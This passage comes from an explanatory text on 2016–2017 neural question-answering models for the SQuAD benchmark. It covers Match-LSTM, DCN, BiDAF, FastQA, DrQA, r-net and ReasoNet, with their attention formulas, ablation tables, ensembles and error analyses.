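Match-LSTM uses attention in one direction only, since each paragraph word gathers information from the question. The Dynamic Coattention Network (DCN), from Salesforce Research in November 2016, adds the reverse. Xiong, Zhong and Socher (2016), in *Dynamic Coattention Networks for Question Answering*, begin with a table of scores for every pair of paragraph word *t* and question word *j*. Each score is the dot product of the two words' lists, meaning that the network multiplies them number by number and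 adds up the results:

*L*ₜⱼ = *d*ₜ · *q*ⱼ

The network uses this table twice. First, for each question word, softmax over the paragraph gives weights *a*ₜⱼ, and a weighted average summarizes the parts of the paragraph that are relevant to that word:

*c*ⱼ = *a*₁ⱼ*d*₁ + *a*₂ⱼ*d*₂ + … + *a*ₘⱼ*d*ₘ

Then, for each paragraph word, softmax over the question gives weights *b*ₜⱼ. With these the network averages both the question words and their summaries:

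*e*ₜ = *b*ₜ₁[*q*₁ ; *c*₁] + *b*ₜ₂[*q*₂ ; *c*₂] + … + *b*ₜₙ[*q*ₙ ; *c*ₙ]

The second step lets information pass between distant parts of the paragraph. If a paragraph mentions falling in two places, the summary for "fall" in the question draws on both. Each place then receives that summary, which includes some information about the other. A two-way LSTM runs over the joined lists [*d*ₜ ; *e*ₜ] and produces the final list for each paragraph word, *u*ₜ. As in Match-LSTM, each text has an extra empty position that can take unneeded weight.

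### A decoder that revises its answer

The DCN's other novelty is in how it picks the span. Xiong and colleagues were concerned that a paragraph may contain several plausible answers and that a network which chooses once cannot recover from a bad choice. Their decoder therefore chooses repeatedly. In round *i* it updates a small memory using the paragraph words at its current start and end positions:

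*h*ᵢ = LSTM(*h*ᵢ₋₁, [*u* at the previous start ; *u* at the previous end])

It then scores every paragraph word as a possible start, given this memory and the previous positions, and takes the highest-scoring word. A separate network of the same design chooses the end word. The process stops when neither position changes, or after four rounds. It took 2.7 rounds on average.

In one published example, the first round finds the right end but the wrong start, and the start is correct by the third round. In another, both positions are wrong in the first round and right in the second. On one question about particle weapons, however, the decoder kept switching between "charged particle beam" and "particle beam weapons" and never settled on either.

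The scoring networks inside the decoder, which Xiong and colleagues call highway maxout networks, compute 16 versions of each number and keep the largest. Xiong and colleagues thought different kinds of questions might need different ways of scoring. The single model reached 75.9 F1 on the test set.

### BiDAF

Bi-Directional Attention Flow (BiDAF) came from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, also in late 2016. Its decoder is simpler than the DCN's, and it does more of its computation in the layers between attention and the answer. Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues describe six layers in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (2016).

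The first two layers turn each word into two vectors, one from its GloVe embedding and one from its spelling. The spelling layer mostly helps with rare words that have no GloVe embedding. A two-way LSTM then adds context. In GloVe, the words closest to "When" include "After", "He" and "But". After the LSTM, the closest words in the paragraphs include 1945, 1991 and 1971. A question that begins with "When" is therefore closer to its likely answers even before the attention step.

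The fourth layer builds a similarity matrix, with one score for each pair of paragraph word *h*ₜ and question word *u*ⱼ:

*S*ₜⱼ = *w* · [*h*ₜ ; *u*ⱼ ; *h*ₜ ∘ *u*ⱼ]

The symbol ∘ means multiplying the two lists number by number without adding up the results, and *w* is a list of trained weights. Take three paragraph words and two question words, with invented scores:

| | causes | fall | Highest in row |
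|---|---|---|---|
| falls | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| under | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| gravity | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Context-to-query attention, where the context is the paragraph and the query is the question, applies softmax along each row. For the paragraph word "falls", it gives "causes" a weight of 0.05 and "fall" a weight of 0.95, so the average question list for "falls", written *ũ*ₜ, comes almost entirely from "fall".

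Query-to-context attention asks which paragraph words matter most to the question. It takes the highest score in each row and applies softmax to those, which gives 0.79 for "falls" and about 0.11 each for "under" and "gravity". A weighted average of the paragraph words follows, written *h̃*, and every paragraph word receives the same copy of it. The network then combines everything:

*g*ₜ = [*h*ₜ ; *ũ*ₜ ; *h*ₜ ∘ *ũ*ₜ ; *h*ₜ ∘ *h̃*]

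BiDAF keeps the original list *h*ₜ unchanged. Many earlier models reduced the paragraph to a single summary at this point, and the "flow" in BiDAF's name refers to passing on the full detail instead.

In this example, attention puts most of its weight on "falls", but the answer is "gravity". The fifth layer, the modeling layer, can connect the two. It is a two-layer, two-way LSTM that runs over the *g*ₜ lists and produces a new list *m*ₜ for each word. The new list for "gravity" can include the information that a strong match with the question lies two words to the left.

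The output layer computes the start and end probabilities:

p(start = *t*) = softmax(*w*₁ · [*g*ₜ ; *m*ₜ])

p(end = *t*) = softmax(*w*₂ · [*g*ₜ ; *m*′ₜ])

Here *m*′ₜ comes from one more LSTM on top of the modeling layer. The program picks the span with the highest product of start and end probabilities, using the one-pass search described above. Training reduces the loss −log p(true start) − log p(true end), averaged over all questions. The loss for a question is about 1.2 if the network gives the true start a probability of 0.6 and the true end 0.5, and about 0.2 if it gives both 0.9.

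BiDAF has about 2.6 million parameters, and training took roughly 20 hours on one graphics card. The single model reached 77.3 F1 on the test set.

### What each part contributed

All three teams ran ablations, which means removing or replacing one part of a model and training it again. The drop in score gives an idea of what the part was worth. These are single-model scores on the development set:

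| Model | Change | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM (boundary, with search) | None | 63.0 | 72.7 |
| | No attention to the question | 45.2 | 55.3 |
| DCN | None | 65.4 | 75.6 |
| | Match-LSTM's one-way attention | 63.7 | 73.7 |
| | Decoder limited to one round | 63.7 | 74.0 |
| | Simpler network in the decoder | 63.8 | 74.4 |
| BiDAF | None | 67.7 | 77.3 |
| | No word embeddings | 55.5 | 66.8 |
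| | No context-to-query attention | 57.2 | 67.7 |
| | No query-to-context attention | 63.6 | 73.7 |
| | Attention that depends on earlier steps | 63.5 | 73.6 |
| | No spelling-based embeddings | 65.0 | 75.4 |

Attention from the paragraph to the question mattered most. Match-LSTM lost 17 points of F1 when it used one fixed summary of the question instead, which left it about 4 points above the logistic regression baseline. BiDAF lost almost 10 points when a plain average of the question words replaced context-to-query attention. Xiong and colleagues removed attention altogether and ran a single LSTM over the question and then the paragraph. That model scored 41.9 F1, below the logistic regression's 51.0.

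The reverse direction added less, about 2 points in the DCN and 3.6 in BiDAF. This makes sense because the reverse direction mostly indicates which part of the paragraph is relevant, and the word-by-word matches already give much of that information.

In Wang and Jiang's Match-LSTM, the attention weights at each passage word depend on the memory of earlier matches. BiDAF computes each weight from a passage word and a question word alone. When Seo and colleagues made BiDAF's weights depend on earlier matches too, F1 fell by 3.7 points. They suspect that attention and memory work better in separate layers, and that this separation keeps a mistake at one word from affecting the weights at the next. Match-LSTM might not improve with the same change, because the experiment tested only BiDAF, which has a strong modeling layer to carry information between words.

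BiDAF computes a score for each pair of paragraph and question words. When Seo and colleagues dropped the product term *h*ₜ ∘ *u*ⱼ from this score, F1 fell from 77.3 to 69.7. Without the product, each score is the sum of a number that depends only on the paragraph word and one that depends only on the question word. The paragraph word's number is the same for every question word, so softmax cancels it out. Every paragraph word then has the same weights over the question, and attention can no longer match one word with another. Unsurprisingly, the F1 of 69.7 is close to the 67.7 of the version with no context-to-query attention.

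Match-LSTM avoids this problem because tanh mixes the two words before the final sum. A BiDAF variant with a similar formula scored 76.4, while one with a plain dot product, as in the DCN, scored 75.5. Wang and Jiang also used products in a stronger version of Match-LSTM, published in 2017, which scored 77.2. They gave the network the number-by-number differences and products of each paragraph word and its matching question average. Removing these lowered the score by 1.8 points, and removing the first LSTM, which adds context before the matching begins, lowered it by 4.3.

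The DCN's decoder, which repeatedly revises its guess at the answer, raised the model's score by 1.6 points. BiDAF scored higher without such a decoder, so repeated guessing was not essential. BiDAF computes its start and end probabilities after three LSTM layers have combined information from the whole paragraph, which may leave less for a second guess to fix.

Small differences in these tables mean little, because each figure comes from a single training run and a network's score varies somewhat with its random starting values. The DCN, for example, scored 75.6 when its decoder used 16 versions of each number, 74.9 with 8 and 75.2 with 4. If more versions helped, 8 should have scored higher than 4.

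### Ensembles

Random variation between runs also explains why ensembles work well. Wang and Jiang combined five boundary models. Seo and colleagues trained BiDAF 12 times with identical settings. For each question, they added up the 12 networks' confidence scores for each answer and chose the answer with the highest total.

Suppose that three networks choose between two answers. One gives the wrong answer a confidence of 0.5 and the right one 0.4, while each of the others gives the wrong answer 0.2 and the right one 0.6. The right answer is chosen because its total is 1.6, compared with 0.9 for the wrong one. Adding up confidence helps when the networks make different mistakes, but not when they all fail on the same question.

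| Model | Single model, test F1 | Ensemble, test F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM | 73.7 | 77.0 |
| DCN | 75.9 | 80.4 |
| BiDAF | 77.3 | 81.1 |

Ensembling raised scores by 3.3 to 4.5 points, more than the reverse direction of attention or the revising decoder did. Training BiDAF's 12 networks took about 240 hours on one graphics card, compared with 20 for the single model, and all 12 had to run on every question. BiDAF's ensemble led the leaderboard when it was submitted.

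### Where the models still failed

Long answers were hard for all of these models. Match-LSTM's boundary model scored close to 72 F1 and 66 EM on one-word answers, but around 56 F1 and 30 EM on answers of more than nine words. Paragraph length made no noticeable difference to the DCN's performance. Xiong and colleagues had expected longer texts to be harder, as they are in machine translation, and concluded that attention let the model pick out the small relevant section and ignore the rest.

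Match-LSTM, the Dynamic Chunk Reader and the DCN all did well on "when" questions and poorly on "why" questions. Dates are easy to recognize and have clear boundaries, while the answer to a "why" question can be almost any kind of phrase. Yu and colleagues found an especially large difference between EM and F1 on "why" questions, which means their Dynamic Chunk Reader often found the right area but not the exact words.

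When the DCN got an answer completely wrong, it usually returned an answer of the right type. Asked who designed the lighting systems that Tesla's company installed, it answered "Robert Lane and Benjamin Vail", the two businessmen who financed the company. The correct answer, Tesla, is in the next sentence of the passage. Some answers that scored zero were correct. Asked for one supplementary source of European Union law, the DCN gave "case law by the Court of Justice", which is in the passage's list of such sources, but the crowdworkers had highlighted another item.

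About 16% of the DCN's answers on the development set scored zero on F1, 22% earned partial credit and 62% were perfect. (The last figure is lower than the model's EM of 65.4, which is impossible for a single run, so the breakdown probably comes from a slightly weaker version.)

Seo and colleagues sorted 50 of BiDAF's errors on EM by cause:

| Cause | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imprecise boundaries | 50% | "1 to 7" instead of "articles 1 to 7" |
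| Complicated or ambiguous grammar | 28% | "A piece of paper" instead of "his last statement", for what someone found written by Luther |
| Paraphrase | 14% | "three-tier" instead of "primary education", for the first stage of Australian schooling |
| Outside knowledge | 4% | "Super Bowl 50" instead of "L", for the game's Roman numeral |
| Several sentences needed | 2% | A long clause instead of "Ethernet attached hosts" |
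| Faulty splitting of the text into words | 2% | "1641-1679" instead of "1679" |

The sample has only 50 errors, so each 2% category is a single question, and the true share of boundary errors could be anywhere from about 36% to 64%. The categories also depend on judgment. For instance, one paragraph says that someone found a piece of paper on which Luther had written his last statement, so a person could reasonably answer the question "What was later discovered written by Luther?" with either the paper or the statement.

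## How much room for improvement did the 2016 results suggest?

In October 2016, Rajpurkar and colleagues compared their logistic regression's F1 of 51.0 with the human score of 86.8 and wrote that this left "plenty of room for the development of more sophisticated models". They calculated that Wang and Jiang's first network had already closed more than half of the gap, and they expected the rest to be "harder to close".

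Whether the gap to the human score had more than halved depended on the choice of human score. The August version of Match-LSTM scored 70.3 F1 on the test set, which left 16.5 of the original 35.8 points against a human score of 86.8, but 20.9 of 40.2 points, slightly more than half, against the leaderboard's 91.2.

### What the makers of rival datasets thought

Several teams published new reading datasets over the next few months, and each had to explain why SQuAD was not enough. Their explanations show how opinion changed, although teams promoting a harder dataset had reason to call the existing ones easy.

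Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *NewsQA*, introduced about 120,000 questions on CNN articles. They wrote that on SQuAD humans "far outperform machines", with 90.5 F1 against 70.0 for the strongest published model, a gap of about 20 points. But they also ran their own test, in which four English speakers scored only 80.7 F1 on 1,000 SQuAD development questions. As the paper noted, that was close to the best single model of the time, which scored 77.8, about 3 points lower.

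Models probably had more room for improvement than the small gap suggests. Trischler and colleagues scored their four testers only against the second group of crowdworkers, so the testers had fewer references to match than a model normally gets. The testers' exact-match (EM) score was 65.0, below BiDAF's 67.7 on the full development set, but hardly anyone at the time would have said that BiDAF read better than people.

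Nguyen, Rosenberg and colleagues (2016), in *MS MARCO*, objected to the task more than to the scores. At Microsoft they had found that people ask a search engine different questions from those crowdworkers write with a text in front of them. They also argued that a span of the text is often an inadequate answer. Their dataset used real Bing queries and answers that people wrote in their own words.

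A year later, Lai, Xie and colleagues (2017) wrote in *RACE* that the existing large datasets already allowed deep learning systems to perform comparably to humans. They blamed the span format, because a program can answer many such questions by searching for matching words. They also took the human EM of 80.3 on SQuAD as a sign that picking spans may not come naturally to people. RACE consists of English exams for Chinese students aged 12 to 18, with four options per question. The best models got 43% right, against a human ceiling of 95%.

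Lai and colleagues compared the kinds of question in the two datasets, using labels that the NewsQA team had given to 1,000 SQuAD questions:

| What the question requires | SQuAD | RACE |
|---|---|---|
| Matching words | 39.8% | 15.8% |
| Recognizing a paraphrase of one sentence | 34.3% | 19.2% |
| Reasoning within one sentence | 8.6% | 33.4% |
| Reasoning across sentences | 11.9% | 25.8% |
| Ambiguous or not answerable | 5.4% | 5.8% |

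About three-quarters of SQuAD questions fall in the top two rows, which suggests that most of the remaining points required little reasoning.

Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) wrote in *TriviaQA* that the best models "often achieve near-human performance levels within months or a year" of a dataset's release, so researchers keep needing harder ones. For their own dataset, they took questions that trivia enthusiasts had written without seeing any particular document, then collected web pages and Wikipedia articles that contained the answers. The documents average 2,895 words, about 20 times the length of a SQuAD paragraph. BiDAF got 40% of the answers exactly right, compared with 68% on SQuAD. The human score was 79.7%, but it mostly reflects how often the documents held enough information to answer the question.

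### Which answers cost the most points

Rajpurkar and colleagues broke down the logistic regression's score by type of answer. Multiplying each type's gap by its share of the questions gives the points it contributed to the overall gap of 39.5 F1 on the development set:

| Answer type | Share of questions | Logistic regression F1 | Human F1 | Contribution to gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 8.9% | 72.1 | 93.9 | 1.9 |
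| Other numbers | 10.9% | 62.5 | 92.9 | 3.3 |
| People | 12.9% | 56.2 | 95.4 | 5.1 |
| Places | 4.4% | 55.4 | 94.1 | 1.7 |
| Other names | 15.3% | 52.2 | 92.6 | 6.2 |
| Common noun phrases | 31.8% | 46.5 | 88.3 | 13.3 |
| Adjective phrases | 3.9% | 37.9 | 86.8 | 1.9 |
| Verb phrases | 5.5% | 31.2 | 82.4 | 2.8 |
| Clauses | 3.7% | 34.3 | 84.5 | 1.9 |
| Other | 2.7% | 34.8 | 86.1 | 1.4 |

The model did worst on verb phrases and clauses, but these answers are rare and account for only about an eighth of the gap with human performance. Names and ordinary noun phrases account for two-thirds. A paragraph may contain dozens of noun phrases but only one or two dates, so the model had many more wrong candidates to choose from when the answer was a noun phrase.

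Grammar was another weakness. Rajpurkar and colleagues measured syntactic divergence, which is how far the structure of a question differs from that of the sentence containing its answer. They started from a word that occurs in both, then followed the grammatical links from that word to the question word (such as "who" or "what") in the question, and to the answer in the sentence. They then counted the changes needed to turn one chain of links into the other, with adding or dropping a link counting as 1 and swapping one counting as 2. If the question and sentence had several words in common, they used the lowest total.

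The question "Who went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak?" and the sentence "Students thronged to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak" have identical chains from "Wittenberg", so the divergence is 0. A question about which department store "is thought to be the first in the world" has a divergence of 4, because the text says Bainbridge's "is often cited as the world's first department store".

The logistic regression's F1 fell as questions diverged more in structure from the answer sentence, while human scores did not. Rajpurkar and colleagues suggested that how steeply a model's score fell could indicate whether it was generalizing in the right way. The fall also suggested room for improvement. In their hand-labeled sample, 64% of questions differed in structure from the answer sentence, so a model that handled rewording well could score much higher.

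Match-LSTM did worst on "why" questions and also struggled with long answers, where its EM fell far more than its F1. So it often found roughly the right text but got the start or end wrong. This is partly because a longer answer has more words that a crowdworker might have left out.

### Right sentence, wrong words

Wadhwa, Chandu and Nyberg (2018), in *Comparative Analysis of Neural QA models on SQuAD*, measured how often models reached the right area. They ran BiDAF, the logistic regression and three neural models from 2017 (R-Net, DrQA and DocQA) on the development set. For each model they computed how often it picked the sentence containing the answer, as well as the usual EM. Subtracting one figure from the other splits the errors in two:

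| Model | EM | Wrong sentence | Right sentence, no exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 40.1 | 16.7 | 43.2 |
| DrQA | 66.0 | 7.6 | 26.4 |
| BiDAF | 67.7 | 8.9 | 23.4 |
| R-Net | 70.1 | 7.6 | 22.3 |
| DocQA | 71.6 | 6.2 | 22.2 |

BiDAF found the right sentence for 91% of the questions, so about 23 of the 32 points it lost on exact match (EM) came from choosing the wrong words within that sentence. It reduced both kinds of error by nearly half compared with the logistic regression.

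Finding the sentence that contains the answer was not very hard on SQuAD. Trischler and colleagues tested a method that needs no training. It scores each sentence by the words it shares with the question, giving rarer words more weight, and picks the highest score. It found the right sentence 79.4% of the time on SQuAD but only 35.4% on NewsQA. SQuAD's shorter texts explain some of the difference. When they joined neighboring SQuAD paragraphs into longer documents, accuracy fell but stayed well above the NewsQA figure.

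Wadhwa and colleagues also found that error rates rose with answer length up to about seven words and then dipped slightly, perhaps because very long answers are nearly whole sentences. Paragraph length made surprisingly little difference.

### Comprehension and annotation habit

Some wrong answers taken from the right sentence show a failure to understand it, not just trouble with where answers start and stop, so 91% is too generous an estimate of how often BiDAF understood the text. Two errors in Wadhwa and colleagues' study are examples. One paragraph says that Honda, Toyota and Nissan set up luxury divisions, "Acura, Lexus and Infiniti, respectively". Asked for a luxury division of Toyota, a model returned all three names. Another sentence begins "Killer T cells are a sub-group of T cells that kill cells". Asked what kind of T cells kill infected cells, a model answered "sub-group".

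BiDAF's creators sorted 50 of its mistakes by hand, and half were imprecise boundaries. This suggests that true boundary errors account for roughly 16 of the 32 points, leaving about 7 for other mistakes within the right sentence and 9 for answers from the wrong sentence. Because the sample is so small, the boundary share could be anywhere from 12 to 21 points.

Models could therefore improve on SQuAD in two ways. They could get better at comprehension, such as working out what "respectively" means, or they could learn crowdworkers' annotation habits, such as whether to highlight "articles 1 to 7" or just "1 to 7". Both answers show the same understanding of the paragraph, but only one may be marked correct.

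Fixing all of BiDAF's boundary errors, and nothing else, would have raised its EM from 67.7 to about 84, above the human score of 82.3. No model could fix them all, since crowdworkers disagree with each other about boundaries, but a model could still raise its EM considerably without understanding the passages any better.

Fixing boundary errors would have raised F1 less than EM, because BiDAF's F1 of 77.3 already included 9.6 points of partial credit. If nearly all of that credit came from boundary errors, fixing them would have brought F1 to about 84 as well, still 7 points below the human score of 91.2. This fits with models later passing the human EM score before the human F1 score.

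Trischler and colleagues found a hint of the same effect. Their model outscored the human testers on SQuAD questions that were ambiguous or lacked enough information, though there were only a small number of these. Such questions have no clearly correct answer, so a model trained to predict what crowdworkers highlight has an advantage over a careful reader.

The two kinds of error are sometimes hard to tell apart. One question in the 2018 study is about the conditions for prescribing a controlled substance. A model answered "issued for a legitimate medical purpose" and left out the requirement that a licensed practitioner issue the prescription. This is a boundary error by the usual definition, but the missing words contain one of the conditions.

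Wadhwa and colleagues sorted 100 errors from each model by type and found that the mix varied between models. BiDAF and DocQA made many boundary errors. R-Net made fewer, but almost 20% of its errors came from missing an inference. DrQA, which relies partly on exact word matches between question and paragraph, most often failed on paraphrases. Every model's errors also included many correct answers that differed from the reference by a word or a unit, which Wadhwa and colleagues saw as a flaw in the annotations.

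### The questions that every model missed

If different models failed on different questions, combining them could provide much of the remaining improvement. Wadhwa and colleagues found that on 13.7% of the questions, none of the five models gave the exact answer. A perfect method for choosing among their answers would therefore have scored 86.3 EM, about 4 points above the human score. No real method could do this, because it would need to know the right answer in advance.

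The models also missed the same questions far more often than they would have by chance. If their errors had been independent, all five would have missed the same question only about 0.6% of the time. One question they all missed was "What is one of the largest music schools in Europe?" The answer is in a long sentence that lists five institutions, most of them with a claim to be the oldest or largest of their kind.

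Rondeau and Hazen (2018) studied what made questions hard for these models in *Systematic Error Analysis of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset*. They were wary of guessing from a few errors, because people tend to explain a model's mistakes by whatever they found difficult themselves. They took six sets of answers from single models and ensembles of BiDAF and two other leading designs, ReasoNet and FusionNet. They called a question easy if all six answers were exact matches, which was true of 55.6% of the development set. For 4.1% of the questions, none of the six answers overlapped even partly with a reference answer.

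They then tested possible explanations by checking whether each one separated the easy questions from the rest. The score below is the chance that a measure ranks a random easy question above a random question from the rest, so 0.50 is no better than a coin toss:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| School grade level of the text | 0.53 |
| Number of question words within ten words of the answer | 0.60 |
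| Whether the answer is a name, date or number | 0.63 |
| Number of competing candidates of the same type | 0.65 |
| Question words, answer type and competition together | 0.71 |

Questions were easier when the answer belonged to a recognizable type and had words from the question nearby. Of the questions whose answer was a date, 83% were easy, compared with 44% of those whose answer was not a name, date or number. How hard the text was for a human reader made almost no difference.

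From this, Rondeau and Hazen inferred a simple strategy that would produce similar successes and failures: identify the type of answer the question needs, list the candidates of that type, and return the one with the most question words around it. One SQuAD paragraph explains that the NFL suspended Roman numerals for Super Bowl 50 and would bring them back for Super Bowl LI. Asked when the numerals would be used again, all the systems gave the paragraph's only date, June 4, 2014, when the NFL announced the suspension.

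A score of 0.71 leaves much unexplained, and Rondeau and Hazen doubted that the networks literally followed these steps. They also fitted and tested their measures on the same questions, which may inflate the result slightly. They suggested that the strategy works because the crowdworkers wrote questions while looking at the paragraph, and the easiest way to do that is to turn a sentence into a question. They could not confirm this without knowing what the workers were thinking.

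Later models made some of the same mistakes. *Bend but Don't Break?* (Pugaliya, Route and colleagues, 2019) examined 100 SQuAD answers from a cut-down version of QANet, a 2018 model, and 100 from BERT, a pre-trained language model, all of which had been scored as completely wrong. The most common error for both models was picking the wrong item of the right type, at 30% for QANet and 34% for BERT. But 7% of the QANet answers and 11% of the BERT answers were factually correct but did not match a reference answer.

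## What raised scores during 2017?

At the end of November 2016, a single BiDAF network scored 77.3 F1 on the SQuAD 1.1 test set. By the end of December 2017, the best single model on Stanford's leaderboard, Alibaba's SLQA+, scored 86.6. Teams mostly kept the design of the 2016 models and added self-attention over the paragraph, repeated passes over the text, attention that drew on every layer of the network, direct training on F1, and contextual embeddings. How much each addition helped depends on how well a plain network does without it, which a German team measured just before 2017 began.

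### FastQA and DrQA

Most teams designed a complicated model and then removed one part at a time to justify it. Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, objected that this method never compares the model with a simple network. They started instead with a two-way LSTM that had no attention between individual words of the paragraph and the question. It condensed the question into a weighted average of its words, then compared this with each paragraph word to predict where the answer starts and ends. It scored 58.2 F1 on the development set, only 7 points above the logistic regression.

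They then attached two numbers to every paragraph word before the LSTM processed it. One is 1 if the word occurs in the question and 0 otherwise. The other grades the match, using the embedding *x*ⱼ of the paragraph word and the embedding *q*ᵢ of each question word:

*s*ᵢⱼ = *v* · (*x*ⱼ ∘ *q*ᵢ)

*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / (exp(*s*ᵢ₁) + … + exp(*s*ᵢₘ))

feature of paragraph word *j* = *a*₁ⱼ + *a*₂ⱼ + … + *a*ₙⱼ

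Here *v* is a list of trained weights, and the softmax runs over the *m* paragraph words, so the values for each question word sum to 1 across the paragraph. If only identical words matched, a question word that occurs once in the paragraph would give that occurrence a value of 1, and one that occurs four times would give each occurrence 0.25. Rare words therefore count for more, and they are usually better clues to the answer's location.

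| Model (development set) | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way LSTM | 48.7 | 58.2 |
| With the 0-or-1 feature | 62.3 | 71.8 |
| With the graded feature | 64.3 | 73.8 |
| With both | 65.5 | 74.9 |
| With both, plus spelling-based embeddings (FastQA) | 67.6 | 76.3 |
| FastQA plus two kinds of attention (FastQAExt) | 69.9 | 78.3 |

The two features together added 16.7 points of F1. Weissenborn and colleagues attribute the gain to the LSTM having less to store. The features let it concentrate on the text around the question's words, whereas an LSTM with no information about the question must keep track of everything somebody might ask about.

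FastQA scored 77.1 on the test set, almost level with single BiDAF's 77.3, although it has no layer that matches the question and paragraph word by word. The extended version, FastQAExt, adds such a layer, in which each paragraph word receives information from the rest of the paragraph and then from the question. FastQAExt scored 78.9 on the test set in December 2016, higher than every other single model with a published result.

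The extension was hard to justify on other grounds. FastQA ran about twice as fast as FastQAExt and used about half the memory. On the development set, FastQAExt correctly answered 589 questions that FastQA missed, but missed 415 that FastQA got right. Weissenborn and colleagues compared the two groups by question type, length and the reasoning required, and found no systematic difference. On NewsQA, a dataset of questions about CNN articles, the extension raised test F1 by only 0.4.

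Facebook AI Research independently arrived at a similar design. Its system, DrQA, answers questions from the whole of Wikipedia by searching for relevant articles and then extracting a span from them. SQuAD supplies the paragraph, so the task requires only the second part, the document reader. The reader attaches a few hand-made features to each paragraph word: whether it occurs in the question, its part of speech, whether it belongs to a name, and how frequent it is. It also adds an attention-weighted average of the question's word embeddings, so that "car" in the paragraph can match "vehicle" in the question. The reader processes the result with a three-layer LSTM, then uses a single matrix of trained weights to compare each paragraph word with a summary of the question.

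DrQA's reader scored 79.4 F1 on the test set in March 2017. ReasoNet, a much more elaborate Microsoft model, had reached the same score six days earlier.

### Comparing the paragraph with itself

The first big step beyond these scores came from r-net, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Gated Self-Matching Networks for Reading Comprehension and Question Answering*, developed at Peking University and Microsoft Research Asia. It starts from Match-LSTM, in which each paragraph word *p*ₜ collects a weighted average *c*ₜ of the question words, and a recurrent network then runs over the pairs. R-net puts a gate in front of that network:

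*g*ₜ = sigmoid(*W* [*p*ₜ ; *c*ₜ])

*v*ₜ = RNN(*v*ₜ₋₁, *g*ₜ ∘ [*p*ₜ ; *c*ₜ])

The sigmoid function squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, so the gate can shrink the input from words that have little to do with the question. (RNN stands for a recurrent network. R-net uses a gated recurrent unit, or GRU, a cheaper relative of the LSTM.)

The larger change addresses the limited memory of recurrent networks, which leaves the list of numbers for a possible answer reflecting mostly the nearby words. If the deciding clue is three sentences away, the network may never connect the two. R-net lets every paragraph word attend directly to every other one:

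*s*ₜⱼ = *w* · tanh(*A* *v*ⱼ + *B* *v*ₜ)

*d*ₜ = *a*ₜ₁*v*₁ + … + *a*ₜₘ*v*ₘ

*h*ₜ = RNN(*h*ₜ₋₁, *g*′ₜ ∘ [*v*ₜ ; *d*ₜ])

The weights *a*ₜⱼ come from applying softmax to the scores *s*ₜⱼ over all *m* paragraph words, and *g*′ₜ is another gate of the same kind. A recurrent network runs over the result in both directions, and an answer pointer like Match-LSTM's then picks the start and end. This weighting is self-attention, which Wang and colleagues call self-matching. An average development paragraph of 141 words needs 19,881 scores, one for each pair of words. In the weights they plotted, the words of one answer, "Egg of Columbus", put most of their weight on "Tesla", "device" and "known" elsewhere in the passage. The weights were spread more evenly for words that were not candidate answers.

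The ablation in the paper covers all four combinations of the two ideas. These are development-set F1 scores:

| | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Without self-matching | 74.7 | 76.7 |
| With self-matching | 77.1 | 79.5 |

Self-matching adds 2.4 points without the gate and 2.8 with it, so the gain from one barely depends on the other. Wang and colleagues also found that the differences were statistically significant (p < 0.05).

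The single model scored 79.7 on the test set in February 2017. The March version, which added a recurrent layer after the self-matching step and may have included other changes, scored 80.7.

Microsoft's Natural Language Computing Group (2017), in *R-NET*, a technical report on that stronger version, listed four ideas that brought no gain:

- A separate model ranked the sentences by how likely they were to contain the answer. It picked the right sentence 86% of the time, while r-net did so more than 92% of the time just by choosing spans.
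- The group supplied grammatical information, such as parts of speech and parse trees, in three different ways.
- It added several steps of inference to the answer layer.
- It trained another network to write questions about Wikipedia text and used these as extra training data. The generated questions were too poor to help.

Self-attention also improved BiDAF. The Allen Institute for AI submitted two systems to the leaderboard on consecutive days in September 2017. Its new implementation of plain BiDAF scored 77.2, and its BiDAF with self-attention scored 81.0. The second system also replaced the LSTMs with GRUs and simplified some of the steps that combine information, so the gain of nearly 4 points may not be due to self-attention alone.

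### Repeated passes over the text

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *ReasoNet*, started from the observation that people often go back to a passage before they answer. Their model does something similar with attention. It encodes the paragraph as a list *m*ᵢ for each word, using attention in both directions as BiDAF does, and keeps a separate state *s*ₜ that starts out as a summary of the question. On each turn it updates the state with whatever the current state draws from the paragraph:

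*a*ₜᵢ = softmax(10 × cos(*W*₁*m*ᵢ, *W*₂*s*ₜ))

*x*ₜ = *a*ₜ₁*m*₁ + *a*ₜ₂*m*₂ + … + *a*ₜₘ*m*ₘ

*s*ₜ₊₁ = GRU(*s*ₜ, *x*ₜ)

The cosine, written cos, measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. Because the state changes after each turn, the model can put weight on different words in the next turn. In a paragraph that says "They hold the UK's biggest national collection", the model could link "They" to the museum galleries named in the question in one turn and find the answer in a later turn.

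After each turn, a small network in ReasoNet computes the probability of stopping. Stopping is an all-or-nothing decision, so ordinary gradient descent cannot train it directly. ReasoNet therefore uses reinforcement learning, which makes choices more likely if they lead to a reward. The reward *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training scales the update for each choice by *r*/*b* − 1, where *b* is the average reward on that question.

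For example, suppose the model would answer wrongly after one turn but correctly after two or three, and it stops after one turn half the time. Then *b* is 0.5. Stopping after two or three turns counts as 1/0.5 − 1 = 1 and becomes more likely, while stopping after one turn counts as −1 and becomes less likely. Computing *b* separately for each question matters because questions need different numbers of turns.

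The ReasoNet paper has no ablation on SQuAD. It treats BiDAF as a single-turn ReasoNet and attributes the difference between their F1 scores, 78.9 for ReasoNet and 77.3 for BiDAF, to ReasoNet's repeated passes over the text. This is weak evidence that the passes helped, because the two teams' systems differ in many other ways.

*An Empirical Analysis of Multiple-Turn Reasoning Strategies in Reading Comprehension Tasks* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) later compared three versions of an extended ReasoNet. On the development set, the model scored 76.7 F1 with one turn, 78.9 with exactly five turns, and 79.4 when it could stop after any turn up to the fifth. Repeated passes therefore added 2.2 points, and the ability to stop early added another 0.5. The second gain was unsurprisingly small, since the model almost never stopped after one or two turns and usually went on to the fourth or fifth.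 The gains appeared for every question type, and the version that could stop early beat the five-turn version mainly on answers of more than three words.

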